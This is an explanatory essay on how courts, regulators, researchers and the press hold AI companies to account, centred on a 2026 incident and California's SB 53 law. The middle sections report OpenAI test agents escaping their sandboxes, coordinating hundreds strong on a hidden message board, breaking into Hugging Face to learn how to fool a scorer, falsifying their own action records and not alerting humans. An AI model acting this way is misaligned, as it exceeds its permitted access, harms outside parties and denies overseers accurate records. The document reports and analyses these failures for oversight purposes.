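# Holding AI companies to account: courts, regulators, watchdogs and an independent public debate

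## What accountability and independence require

If an AI company's product injures someone, several institutions can help make the company explain itself and face consequences if the explanation is bad. A court can order it to hand over documents, a regulator can open an inquiry, a legislature can call the chief executive to testify, and a newspaper can print what an engineer tells it. This is called accountability. The word comes from bookkeeping. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) traces it to England in 1085, when William I made property holders declare their possessions to royal agents. It now mostly refers to powerful people and organisations having to account for themselves, rather than subjects accounting to a king.

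### A relationship with consequences

Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, complained that the term "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions, and he wanted a definition narrow enough to check against the facts. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. A forum can be as large as a parliament or as small as one journalist, and the duty can be informal or even self-imposed, as when an organisation volunteers for an audit. Self-imposed duties matter for AI because outsiders often need a company's permission to examine its models.

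Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens thinks it should, because without them an actor is only passing on information. He requires only that a sanction be possible, and it can take many forms, such as a fine, a ruined career or the embarrassment of explaining oneself on television. The forum doesn't have to impose it. An ombudsman who finds mismanagement in a government agency usually can't order a remedy, but parliament can put pressure on the minister. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds all the parts of accountability in Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that limited the English king's powers. Twenty-five elected barons formed the forum. Any four of them could take a complaint to the king and demand redress, and if he refused, they could use force.

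Formal powers don't guarantee accountability. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recalls that Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concerns for years. It never used the strongest one, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. The "possibility" of a sanction should therefore mean that the actor believes the forum might really impose it.

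### Four things that look like accountability

Answerability is the duty to explain, with no consequence attached. For example, an outside tester may be allowed to question an AI laboratory's engineers and publish the answers, while the laboratory has no obligation to act on the findings. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this describes most laboratories today. They propose that companies record a named person for every consequential decision, but acknowledge that such a record gives only answerability if it can change nothing. Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, which makes the line between answerability and accountability less clear, because whether a damning report holds a company to account then depends on how its readers respond.

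Transparency requires even less. A company is being transparent when it posts a new model's safety tests on its website, even if no one has the job of reading them or the right to ask about the tests it left out. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, add that a company that chooses what to disclose also steers the scrutiny it gets. They cite evidence that the contents of online platforms' political advertising archives influenced what journalists covered during elections.

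Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. If the software in a driverless car causes a crash, the injured person can claim against the manufacturer. The manufacturer or its insurer may settle at once, in which case the victim is paid but no one gets an explanation. Conversely, a regulator may demand a full account of a near miss that hurt no one and for which no one is liable.

Internal responsibility means that someone inside the company has the job of saying no. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a non-profit board to guard its public mission. In late 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff threatened to resign and investors pressed for his return. He came back, and most of the board's members left. Cohen and Suzor observe that the board never gave the people affected a clear and persuasive reason for its decision, which made the decision look arbitrary. They also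 list ethics bodies that companies dissolved, including Google's AI ethics board and Twitter's Trust and Safety Council.

### Who answers, and by what standard

A forum also needs an actor to question. The usual difficulty is what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that an outsider can't tell who did what. Courts often get round this by holding the organisation itself to account. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that some uses of AI leave no one to hold accountable. Its example is OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. One such agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and its operator could not be identified. The researchers had drawn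 up a list of 20 conditions that defeat accountability, based on 15 papers and 27 interviews, and they found 17 of them in this case.

They conclude that no amount of effort within such an arrangement will produce accountability, so the arrangement itself has to change. They picked the case to illustrate the framework, so it can't show how common the problem is. When a registered company with known officers trains and sells a model, responsibility is still hard to assign among the many people involved, but a court can at least address the company.

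Judging an explanation requires some rule or expectation to judge it by, and for AI many of these remain in dispute. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, holds that accountability can verify whether someone complied with a norm but cannot supply the norm. He thinks a duty to give accounts still helps before the rules exist, because it exposes egregious wrongdoing and gives lawmakers something to build on. He also warns that people can agree that an institution should be accountable while having different ideas of whom it should answer to. According to research he cites, the World Bank answers well to the governments that authorise it but badly to the people its decisions affect. An AI company could likewise be fully accountable to its shareholders without being accountable to the public.

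### The public as a forum

Courts and regulators often act on what others have found out, and much of that finding out happens in what the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas called the public sphere. Habermas (1974), in *The Public Sphere*, an encyclopedia article first published in German in 1964, describes it as the part of social life where private citizens freely discuss matters of general interest and so form a public opinion. It is open to everyone and separate from the state, and citizens use it to criticise and control those who govern. He thought it was decaying. Large organisations made deals with the state and each other in private, then put on a show of openness to win public approval, much as a medieval lord displayed his power before the people. He called this "refeudalization". He proposed extending the demand for accessible information from the state to every organisation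 that deals with it, which would include most large companies. Habermas (2022), in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation*, worries that online platforms carry other people's words without an editor's responsibility for them, while the press, which used to do the sifting, shrinks. In Germany the reach of printed newspapers and magazines fell from 60 per cent in 2005 to 22 per cent in 2020. He admits that such figures are only indirect evidence about the quality of debate.

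Cohen and Suzor ask what the public would need in order to challenge an AI company's decisions, and they name three conditions.

Accountability depends partly on whether people harmed by a system can organise. They have to find each other and pool their money and knowledge, yet most appeal procedures take complaints from one person at a time. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, for example, was an automated system that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients. Its errors came out through the combined effect of complaints to the department, a social media campaign, press coverage that began with a whistleblower, class actions, an ombudsman's investigation, several Senate inquiries and finally a Royal Commission.

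Another requirement is a separation of powers, in which many partly independent bodies inside and outside the firm check one another. Each body needs protection against arbitrary dismissal and rules against conflicts of interest.

Accountability and independence also require information from outside AI firms, so that the firms are not the "sole narrators" of what their systems do. Outside checks will always depend partly on what the companies report about themselves, just as financial auditors rely on a company's internal auditors and bank regulators rely on the banks' own models in some of their stress tests.

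### Capture, and the price of avoiding it

A forum is independent to the extent that those it judges do not control it. Capture is the process by which it comes to serve their interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whose broader definition of regulatory capture covers any influence of special interests on what the state does. The paper argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology moves fast, resources are concentrated, and the companies know far more than the officials.

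A company can compromise its overseers' independence most obviously through appointments. If it picks them or can end their contracts, they know that a hostile finding may lose them their positions. Money works in much the same way. The energy company Enron paid the accountants Arthur Andersen millions, Arthur Andersen approved its accounts, and both firms collapsed. Even without payment, overseers can be compromised by depending on the company for information. In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, which Rosenbacke and colleagues also cite, the American regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. Agencies also often hire from the industry they regulate, and an official who hopes to work in that industry next has a reason to be lenient.

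Regulatory capture doesn't have to involve corruption. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulators find it hard not to defer to people who know more than they do, and gives this as one reason not to create a central AI regulator. It also points to groups whose incomes AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. These groups would have their own reasons to pressure such a regulator, so capture could hurt AI companies as well as help them.

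Closing these routes distances agencies from technical expertise. Agencies recruit from industry partly because people there have the knowledge they need. An agency that hired nobody from an AI laboratory and accepted no briefings from one would be more independent, but it might not understand the technology it was overseeing. NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check software that could endanger astronauts. This provides both independence and competence, but it requires paying for a second set of experts. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a similar arrangement inside AI laboratories and accept that their supervisor might still depend on the laboratory for information, access and skill.

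### The case for leaving it to the market

Some people think most of these accountability mechanisms are unnecessary. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that advises on policy but does not regulate, asked how to build an accountability system for AI. Chilson and Rinehart, in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (2023), replied that one already exists. They argue that a firm that sells a bad product loses customers to its rivals as reviews and reputation spread the news, and that investors notice. Companies also pay for audits and certificates that no law requires, because buyers ask for them. In addition, general laws cover discrimination, deceptive business practices and defective products. Chilson and Rinehart use driverless cars as one example.

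On this view, a new institution has to show that it would do better without doing too much harm. Large firms can comply more easily than newcomers, so rules can reduce the competition that held the large firms to account. Staff shift their attention from pleasing customers to meeting formal requirements. Established firms may also shape the rules to their own advantage. Remedies can also achieve less than intended. In one experiment that Chilson and Rinehart cite, simpler privacy notices made no significant difference to what people understood or were willing to disclose.

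The argument assumes that buyers can see the harm, can switch to another product, and are the ones harmed. Kun's example of market pressure that works, a Wi-Fi hotspot, meets all three conditions. If it won't connect to some devices, the owner notices and buys another brand, and no one else suffers. Kun doubts that markets or the law are yet strong enough to put the same pressure on makers of AI products, though he asserts this more than he demonstrates it. Chilson and Rinehart themselves allow that markets can fail when sellers know much more than buyers or when third parties are harmed. But they did not concede that buyers might be unable to switch, and said in 2023 that they saw no evidence of concentrated market power in AI.

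Each premise is a factual claim that may hold for one product but not another. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, harming an outsider rather than a customer. Where all three premises hold, a new institution probably adds little besides cost. Where one fails, customers can't discipline the company, but showing that a regulator or a court would do it well requires a further argument. The two camps also disagree less than they seem to, because a product liability suit is itself a forum in Bovens's sense. They disagree about whether the existing forums have enough information and power to act.

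### Six questions for any forum

The same six questions can be put to a court, a regulator, a private watchdog or a newspaper.

1. Who learns of the harm? It may be the victim, the public, a regulator, or only the company.
2. Who can compel evidence? A forum that has to ask politely sees what the company chooses to show.
3. Who judges the conduct, and by what standard?
4. What consequence follows, and does the forum impose it or hand the matter to someone else?
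5. Who appoints the forum's members and pays for its work?
6. Who can remove those members, cut their powers or abolish the forum altogether? This may be the company, but it may equally be a government that finds the forum inconvenient.

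## The Hugging Face break-in and its investigators

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 its staff discovered a break-in on its servers, which turned out to be the work of a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. No one at OpenAI had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, and no one at OpenAI knew about the attack for about a week. Most of what the public knows about the break-in comes from the two companies and from three outside researchers to whom OpenAI gave limited access.

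### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated computer environments that are supposed to keep them off the internet and usually away from each other. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, an agent that lacked a file left a note on a shared internal service on 12 May, asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around that time a team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of activity.

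On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use security flaws. They recognised that agents were using the shared service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the service offline. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July, found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service, and rebuilt it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

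OpenAI's shorter account for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident were unaware of the message board and of what the agents' communication meant. One team had seen signs of the board in May and other staff had identified it on 27 June, but the people in charge a week later apparently still didn't know about it. Bovens's problem of many hands, which usually troubles outsiders, affected insiders here too.

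By 8 July the agents had built a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

### The victim publishes first

Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff cut off the agents' access on 13 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company told users that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know which model was responsible.

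Staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters couldn't distinguish someone studying an attack from someone launching one. They then switched to a model that anyone can download and ran it on their own machines.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring detected strange activity in its research systems, where agents were taking control of a group of machines. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. When they warned Hugging Face on 20 July, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its break-in. The two companies had been investigating the same event, as OpenAI announced on 21 July.

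If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI might still have traced it, since its own alert and search turned up the stolen credentials. But the public would have depended on OpenAI to disclose it. As KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that week, no rule in force required AI companies to tell the public about such incidents, and OpenAI didn't owe California a confidential report either, because the state's law doesn't cover this kind of test.

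The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. It was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

The fuller story took another five weeks to come out. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions at a press event on 23 July, and Fortune (2026) reported the next day that the company had promised a technical report without giving a date. Hugging Face published its own detailed account on 29 July. OpenAI staff spoke at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August, and the company published its 37-page report three weeks later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found OpenAI's report notably less technical than Hugging Face's,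 which included lines of code and evidence from its systems. She also noted that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

### What the outside researchers found

METR is a non-profit research group that tests AI models and studies how they misbehave. Shortly after OpenAI's July disclosure, it called for deeper investigations of the most serious incidents, ideally by independent researchers. According to The Decoder, METR wanted the investigations to establish what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them.

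On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, investigate alongside Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They published their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on the same day that OpenAI published its own. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale.

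The researchers also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their test within hours of finding each other, but they assumed that the scorer would disqualify answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. These findings corrected the explanation OpenAI gave in July, that the agents thought Hugging Face might hold the answers, which much of the press had described as an attempt to steal them.

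Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, and agents stuck on those tasks searched widely for a way to cheat. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of 533 agents active on the message board when the attack took off, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it. The researchers searched the records for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

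What the researchers could learn depended on what OpenAI gave them, which changed during the investigation. The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers began with about 80 transcripts, records of everything an agent did and wrote, and received about 200 more during the visit. OpenAI had selected these transcripts, and the researchers said in their drafts that they couldn't tell how complete the set was. OpenAI invited them back twice. When it repeated one of the researchers' checks, it found that the transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the activity related to the attack. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied roughly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that the researchers could inspect. The final collection covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the message board.

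The extra material changed the findings. The researchers learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained such falsifications, all of them small tests. An investigation limited to two days would have missed this. OpenAI provided more data in response to the researchers' objections about what was missing, which is a good argument for letting investigators publish such objections.

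The best-established findings in the case include that agents in separate sandboxes coordinated on a large scale and that hundreds of them attacked another company. The message board, the transcripts and Hugging Face's logs all support this. The explanation of why the agents did it is less certain. The material was far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to analyse it. It made mistakes that they took a while to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. They also couldn't run experiments on the main model, which OpenAI had barred its own researchers from accessing too.

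### What the terms left out

OpenAI set the period that the researchers could study, from 26 June to 13 July. It said the period began when a model first gained administrator access to the shared service and ended with the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These 18 days exclude the first warnings in May and most of the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards, and the researchers saw only one transcript from before the message board was wiped in early July. For the days in between, they had OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps.

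The limits on topics probably mattered more than the dates. The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. Everything else was out of scope, including how well the company's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.

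On 27 June, the day of the alert, staff looked at the agents' activity and advised against stopping the test. This was well within the 18-day window, but the researchers couldn't assess the advice because their seven questions didn't cover the company's response. A longer window with the same questions wouldn't have helped.

They also gave up three subjects from an earlier METR outline for such investigations: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The question about training had been central to METR's public call only days before.

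A reader can therefore learn a good deal about what the agents did but little about how OpenAI ran its tests. Questions about the company include which employees saw the activity in May, whom they told, why the tests resumed on 7 July and whether the new safeguards would stop a repeat. OpenAI answers some of these in its own report, but the researchers didn't see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it. OpenAI is unlikely to have invented such embarrassing admissions about May and June, but an outsider can't tell whether it left anything out.

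OpenAI also had some control over the text. The researchers were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but the company could remove any other information that wasn't already public. It allowed them thirty direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. They changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to its comments on the drafts. They kept the right to tell readers if OpenAI had removed something important and the two sides couldn't agree how to describe it. They reported that, apart from cases they marked in the text, it had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

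### Why they accepted, and what Calvin objected to

The researchers took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they were aware their report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in after the next serious incident. They acknowledge that this pressure affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and think the exercise sets an "excellent precedent".

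That dependence is a weakness, but the investigators' defence is reasonable. No one could make OpenAI let them in, and if they had refused the terms, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's word for what happened inside its systems. They obtained more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and reached an explanation of the attack that differed from the familiar one.

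OpenAI presents its response to the break-in as an example of openness. It calls the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and says it gave updates on its blog and at Black Hat because it thinks the wider community should share in the lessons. It points out that it brought in METR and Redwood, that outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike checked its main findings, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees its safety work. It also says that its report covers only technical lessons and that it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. That review covers much of what the outside researchers had to leave out.

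Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, had been critical from the start. In July he told KQED that a Californian salad company linked to a disease outbreak had withdrawn its lettuce while the authorities investigated, whereas OpenAI seemed to be saying that the problem might happen again and get worse. OpenAI says it stopped all training and use of the main model soon afterwards, on 25 July.

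His later criticism, in an interview with the San Francisco news site Mission Local, is harder to answer. He thought the researchers had done a good job, but said their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". He called it an open question what the company knew and when, and said it seemed to have carried on as usual despite red flags. OpenAI's report gives some dates, and the company did at least respond to one of the red flags by rebuilding the shared service in July. But nobody outside the company has been able to judge whether the people who saw the other red flags behaved reasonably.

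### Other incidents and other inquiries

OpenAI's disclosure led at least one rival to check its own records. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the working systems of real organisations. Meta also said that its models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In July KQED had asked how often this happened at companies that chose not to mention it. The later disclosures show that OpenAI's case wasn't the only one, but they don't show how often such break-ins happen, because each company decided for itself how to search and what to announce.

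The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, also made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief, on 21 September. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary, the panel found that engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The panel treated the incident as an early warning of one way that humans could lose control of AI, and concluded that stopping these agents offers no assurance of controlling more capable ones. The panel had less reason to be tactful because OpenAI doesn't appoint it or control its access to future work. But most of the facts in the summary match what OpenAI and the outside researchers had already published, so the brief seems to have added an independent reading of the evidence more than new evidence about the company.

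Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident in May, which the company had not disclosed, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. The incident bears directly on whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a pattern, one of the subjects that Wijk and colleagues had agreed to leave out. It also suggests that the August reports, though long, gave readers an incomplete picture of what OpenAI's agents had been doing that spring.

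Mission Local reported that members of Congress had demanded key documents from OpenAI "to little avail". A company faces no penalty for ignoring a letter from an individual member unless a committee follows up with a subpoena. State attorneys general had stronger powers. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and others asked the company to preserve its internal documents. California's attorney general announced his own investigation.

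## California's reporting law

California already had a law on the most capable AI models when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first American law of its kind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires AI developers to publish their safety plans, follow them, and report serious incidents to the state. But in August 2026, a state official told lawmakers that the break-in fell below the reporting threshold.

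### Who has to do what

*Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as reproduced by LegiScan, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has further duties. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) notes that only a few companies may meet these thresholds so far.

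A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also cover how the company protects its model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to copy a model, and the risks from models used internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

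Developers must also publish a transparency report whenever they release a new frontier model. Smaller developers need only cover basics such as the model's intended uses. Large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. The report is required only once people outside the company can use the model, and access for outside testers doesn't count. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so OpenAI would never have had to publish a report on it.

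For models like that one, the law relies on confidential summaries. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it picks, a large developer sends the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, although it might then breach its own framework.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects some employees who report dangers.

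Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. The employees the law protects can bring their own suits over retaliation. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under this law if it doesn't.

### Why the break-in fell outside the law

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require somebody to have suffered serious harm.

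One kind of reportable incident is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury. The agents took control of some of OpenAI's own machines, but even if they had reached any weights there, this category would not apply because nobody was hurt.

Another reportable incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The law defines catastrophic risk by conduct and scale. The conduct can be a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The break-in fits the description of a cyberattack and probably of an escape. The scale is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.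 The law includes intangible property, so stolen code can count, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't. Nobody has suggested that the four private collections of code were worth close to $1 billion.

The law also covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but again no one was injured.

The remaining kind requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, was designed to elicit hacking. KQED therefore described the exclusion too broadly when it reported in July that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation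 OpenAI was running. The agents did practise some deception, since Wijk and colleagues found that some had falsified their own records.

The element most likely to fail is therefore the increase in catastrophic risk. The falsifications were small tests, and OpenAI could argue that they did not make a disaster materially more likely. Someone else could reply that the risk did increase when hundreds of agents attacked another company while some of them practised tampering with their logs. The statute doesn't explain how to measure the increase, and the company is the first to judge whether to report.

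The state read the law narrowly. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. This was sixteen days before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports, so the public did not yet know about the falsified records. An agency spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem.

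That answer is weak in this case, because the AI models were the attackers. It is sensible as a general principle, since an office that received a report of every stolen password at every AI company would have trouble finding the few that mattered. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the reporting thresholds when the law passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

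### Who sees the reports

Even a report that met the threshold would not reach the public. California normally lets anyone request government documents, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' disclosures. The legislature said it exempted them because publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports that developers send. It or the attorney general may, but need not, pass incident reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering trade secrets and security. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the internal-use summaries. Members of the public can submit incident reports through the same portal as the companies, but the office can choose whether to review those.

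From 1 January 2027 the agency must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The information will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers won't learn which models were involved, as the non-profit news site CalMatters pointed out before the law took effect. If the agency applies the threshold to other incidents as it did to the Hugging Face break-in, the first report may cover very few incidents.

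In Bovens's terms, SB 53 creates a forum that can receive an account of an incident in private, while the public gets only the documents that companies write about their own plans and products. Confidentiality helps because a company may describe a security flaw more frankly to an official than to the public, which includes people who might exploit it. But outsiders can't tell whether the official read the report or acted on it.

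### The bill Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had tried for a stronger law in 2024. That bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, pay for an outside audit every year, and maintain the ability to shut their models down. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would also have set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used in training.

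Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and OpenAI's leaders also opposed it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give people "a false sense of security" about how well the state had AI under control. SB 53 is open to much the same objection because it also covers only models above a very high threshold of computing power.

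After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. A California Assembly committee analysis described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach as very light-touch. SB 53 omitted the earlier bill's audits and shutdown requirement.

Wiener told Mission Local in September 2026 that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He had an interest in saying so, as the bill's author and a candidate for Congress at the time, but the bill's wording partly supports him. It defined a reportable incident as one that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, for example through a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and it did not require that anyone had been hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had risen, as it could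 under SB 53's deception clause, but it would have had fewer other conditions to dispute.

It's harder to say what the bill would have achieved. A shutdown switch is useful only once someone knows there is something to shut down, and OpenAI didn't know about the attack for about a week. Audits look more promising, because an auditor with a mandate to examine safety practices could have asked why the warnings of May and June didn't reach the people in charge in July. The outside researchers had agreed not to examine that question. But an annual audit might have come months too early or too late.

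Some opponents of SB 1047 have not changed their minds. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local they had no regrets, and Khanna said the federal government should regulate AI instead. Newsom still describes the veto as "the right decision at the time".

### Rules that companies write for themselves

SB 53 lets each company choose its own precautions and holds it to what it has published, but sets no minimum level of safety. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench methods that don't work, while waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to serious risks. The law is meant to produce that evidence. It relies on the companies, which have much of the expertise, to design and disclose their own precautions, and on public bodies to verify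 the companies' claims.

SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. It gives the Office of Emergency Services documents to read, but no power to inspect a laboratory or question its engineers. The attorney general can go to court but first needs some reason to suspect a violation. Ziosi and colleagues, writing for Carnegie, accept that California will have to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

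Some of the people who worked on the Carnegie analysis have since moved to institutions it discusses. Michael Chen, an author, is now at the Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another author, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, has joined OpenAI. The analysis discloses these moves. They don't show that anyone slanted the work, but they suggest that the companies and their overseers are recruiting from the same small group of experts, which is a common cause of regulatory capture.

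*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), published by Americans for Responsible Innovation two months after Newsom signed the law, raised a more basic objection. A company could comply by publishing a framework saying it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also drop an awkward promise by publishing an updated policy. Lechterman's warning that accountability can't supply its own norms applies here, because the company being checked writes the norms.

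In September 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating this part of SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirements. The framework commits the company to assessing each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The model gets a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier calls for particular precautions.

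OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The accompanying documents gave no tiers for any of the four dangers. They included evaluations under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for hacking ability. But that policy doesn't assess loss of control.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements.

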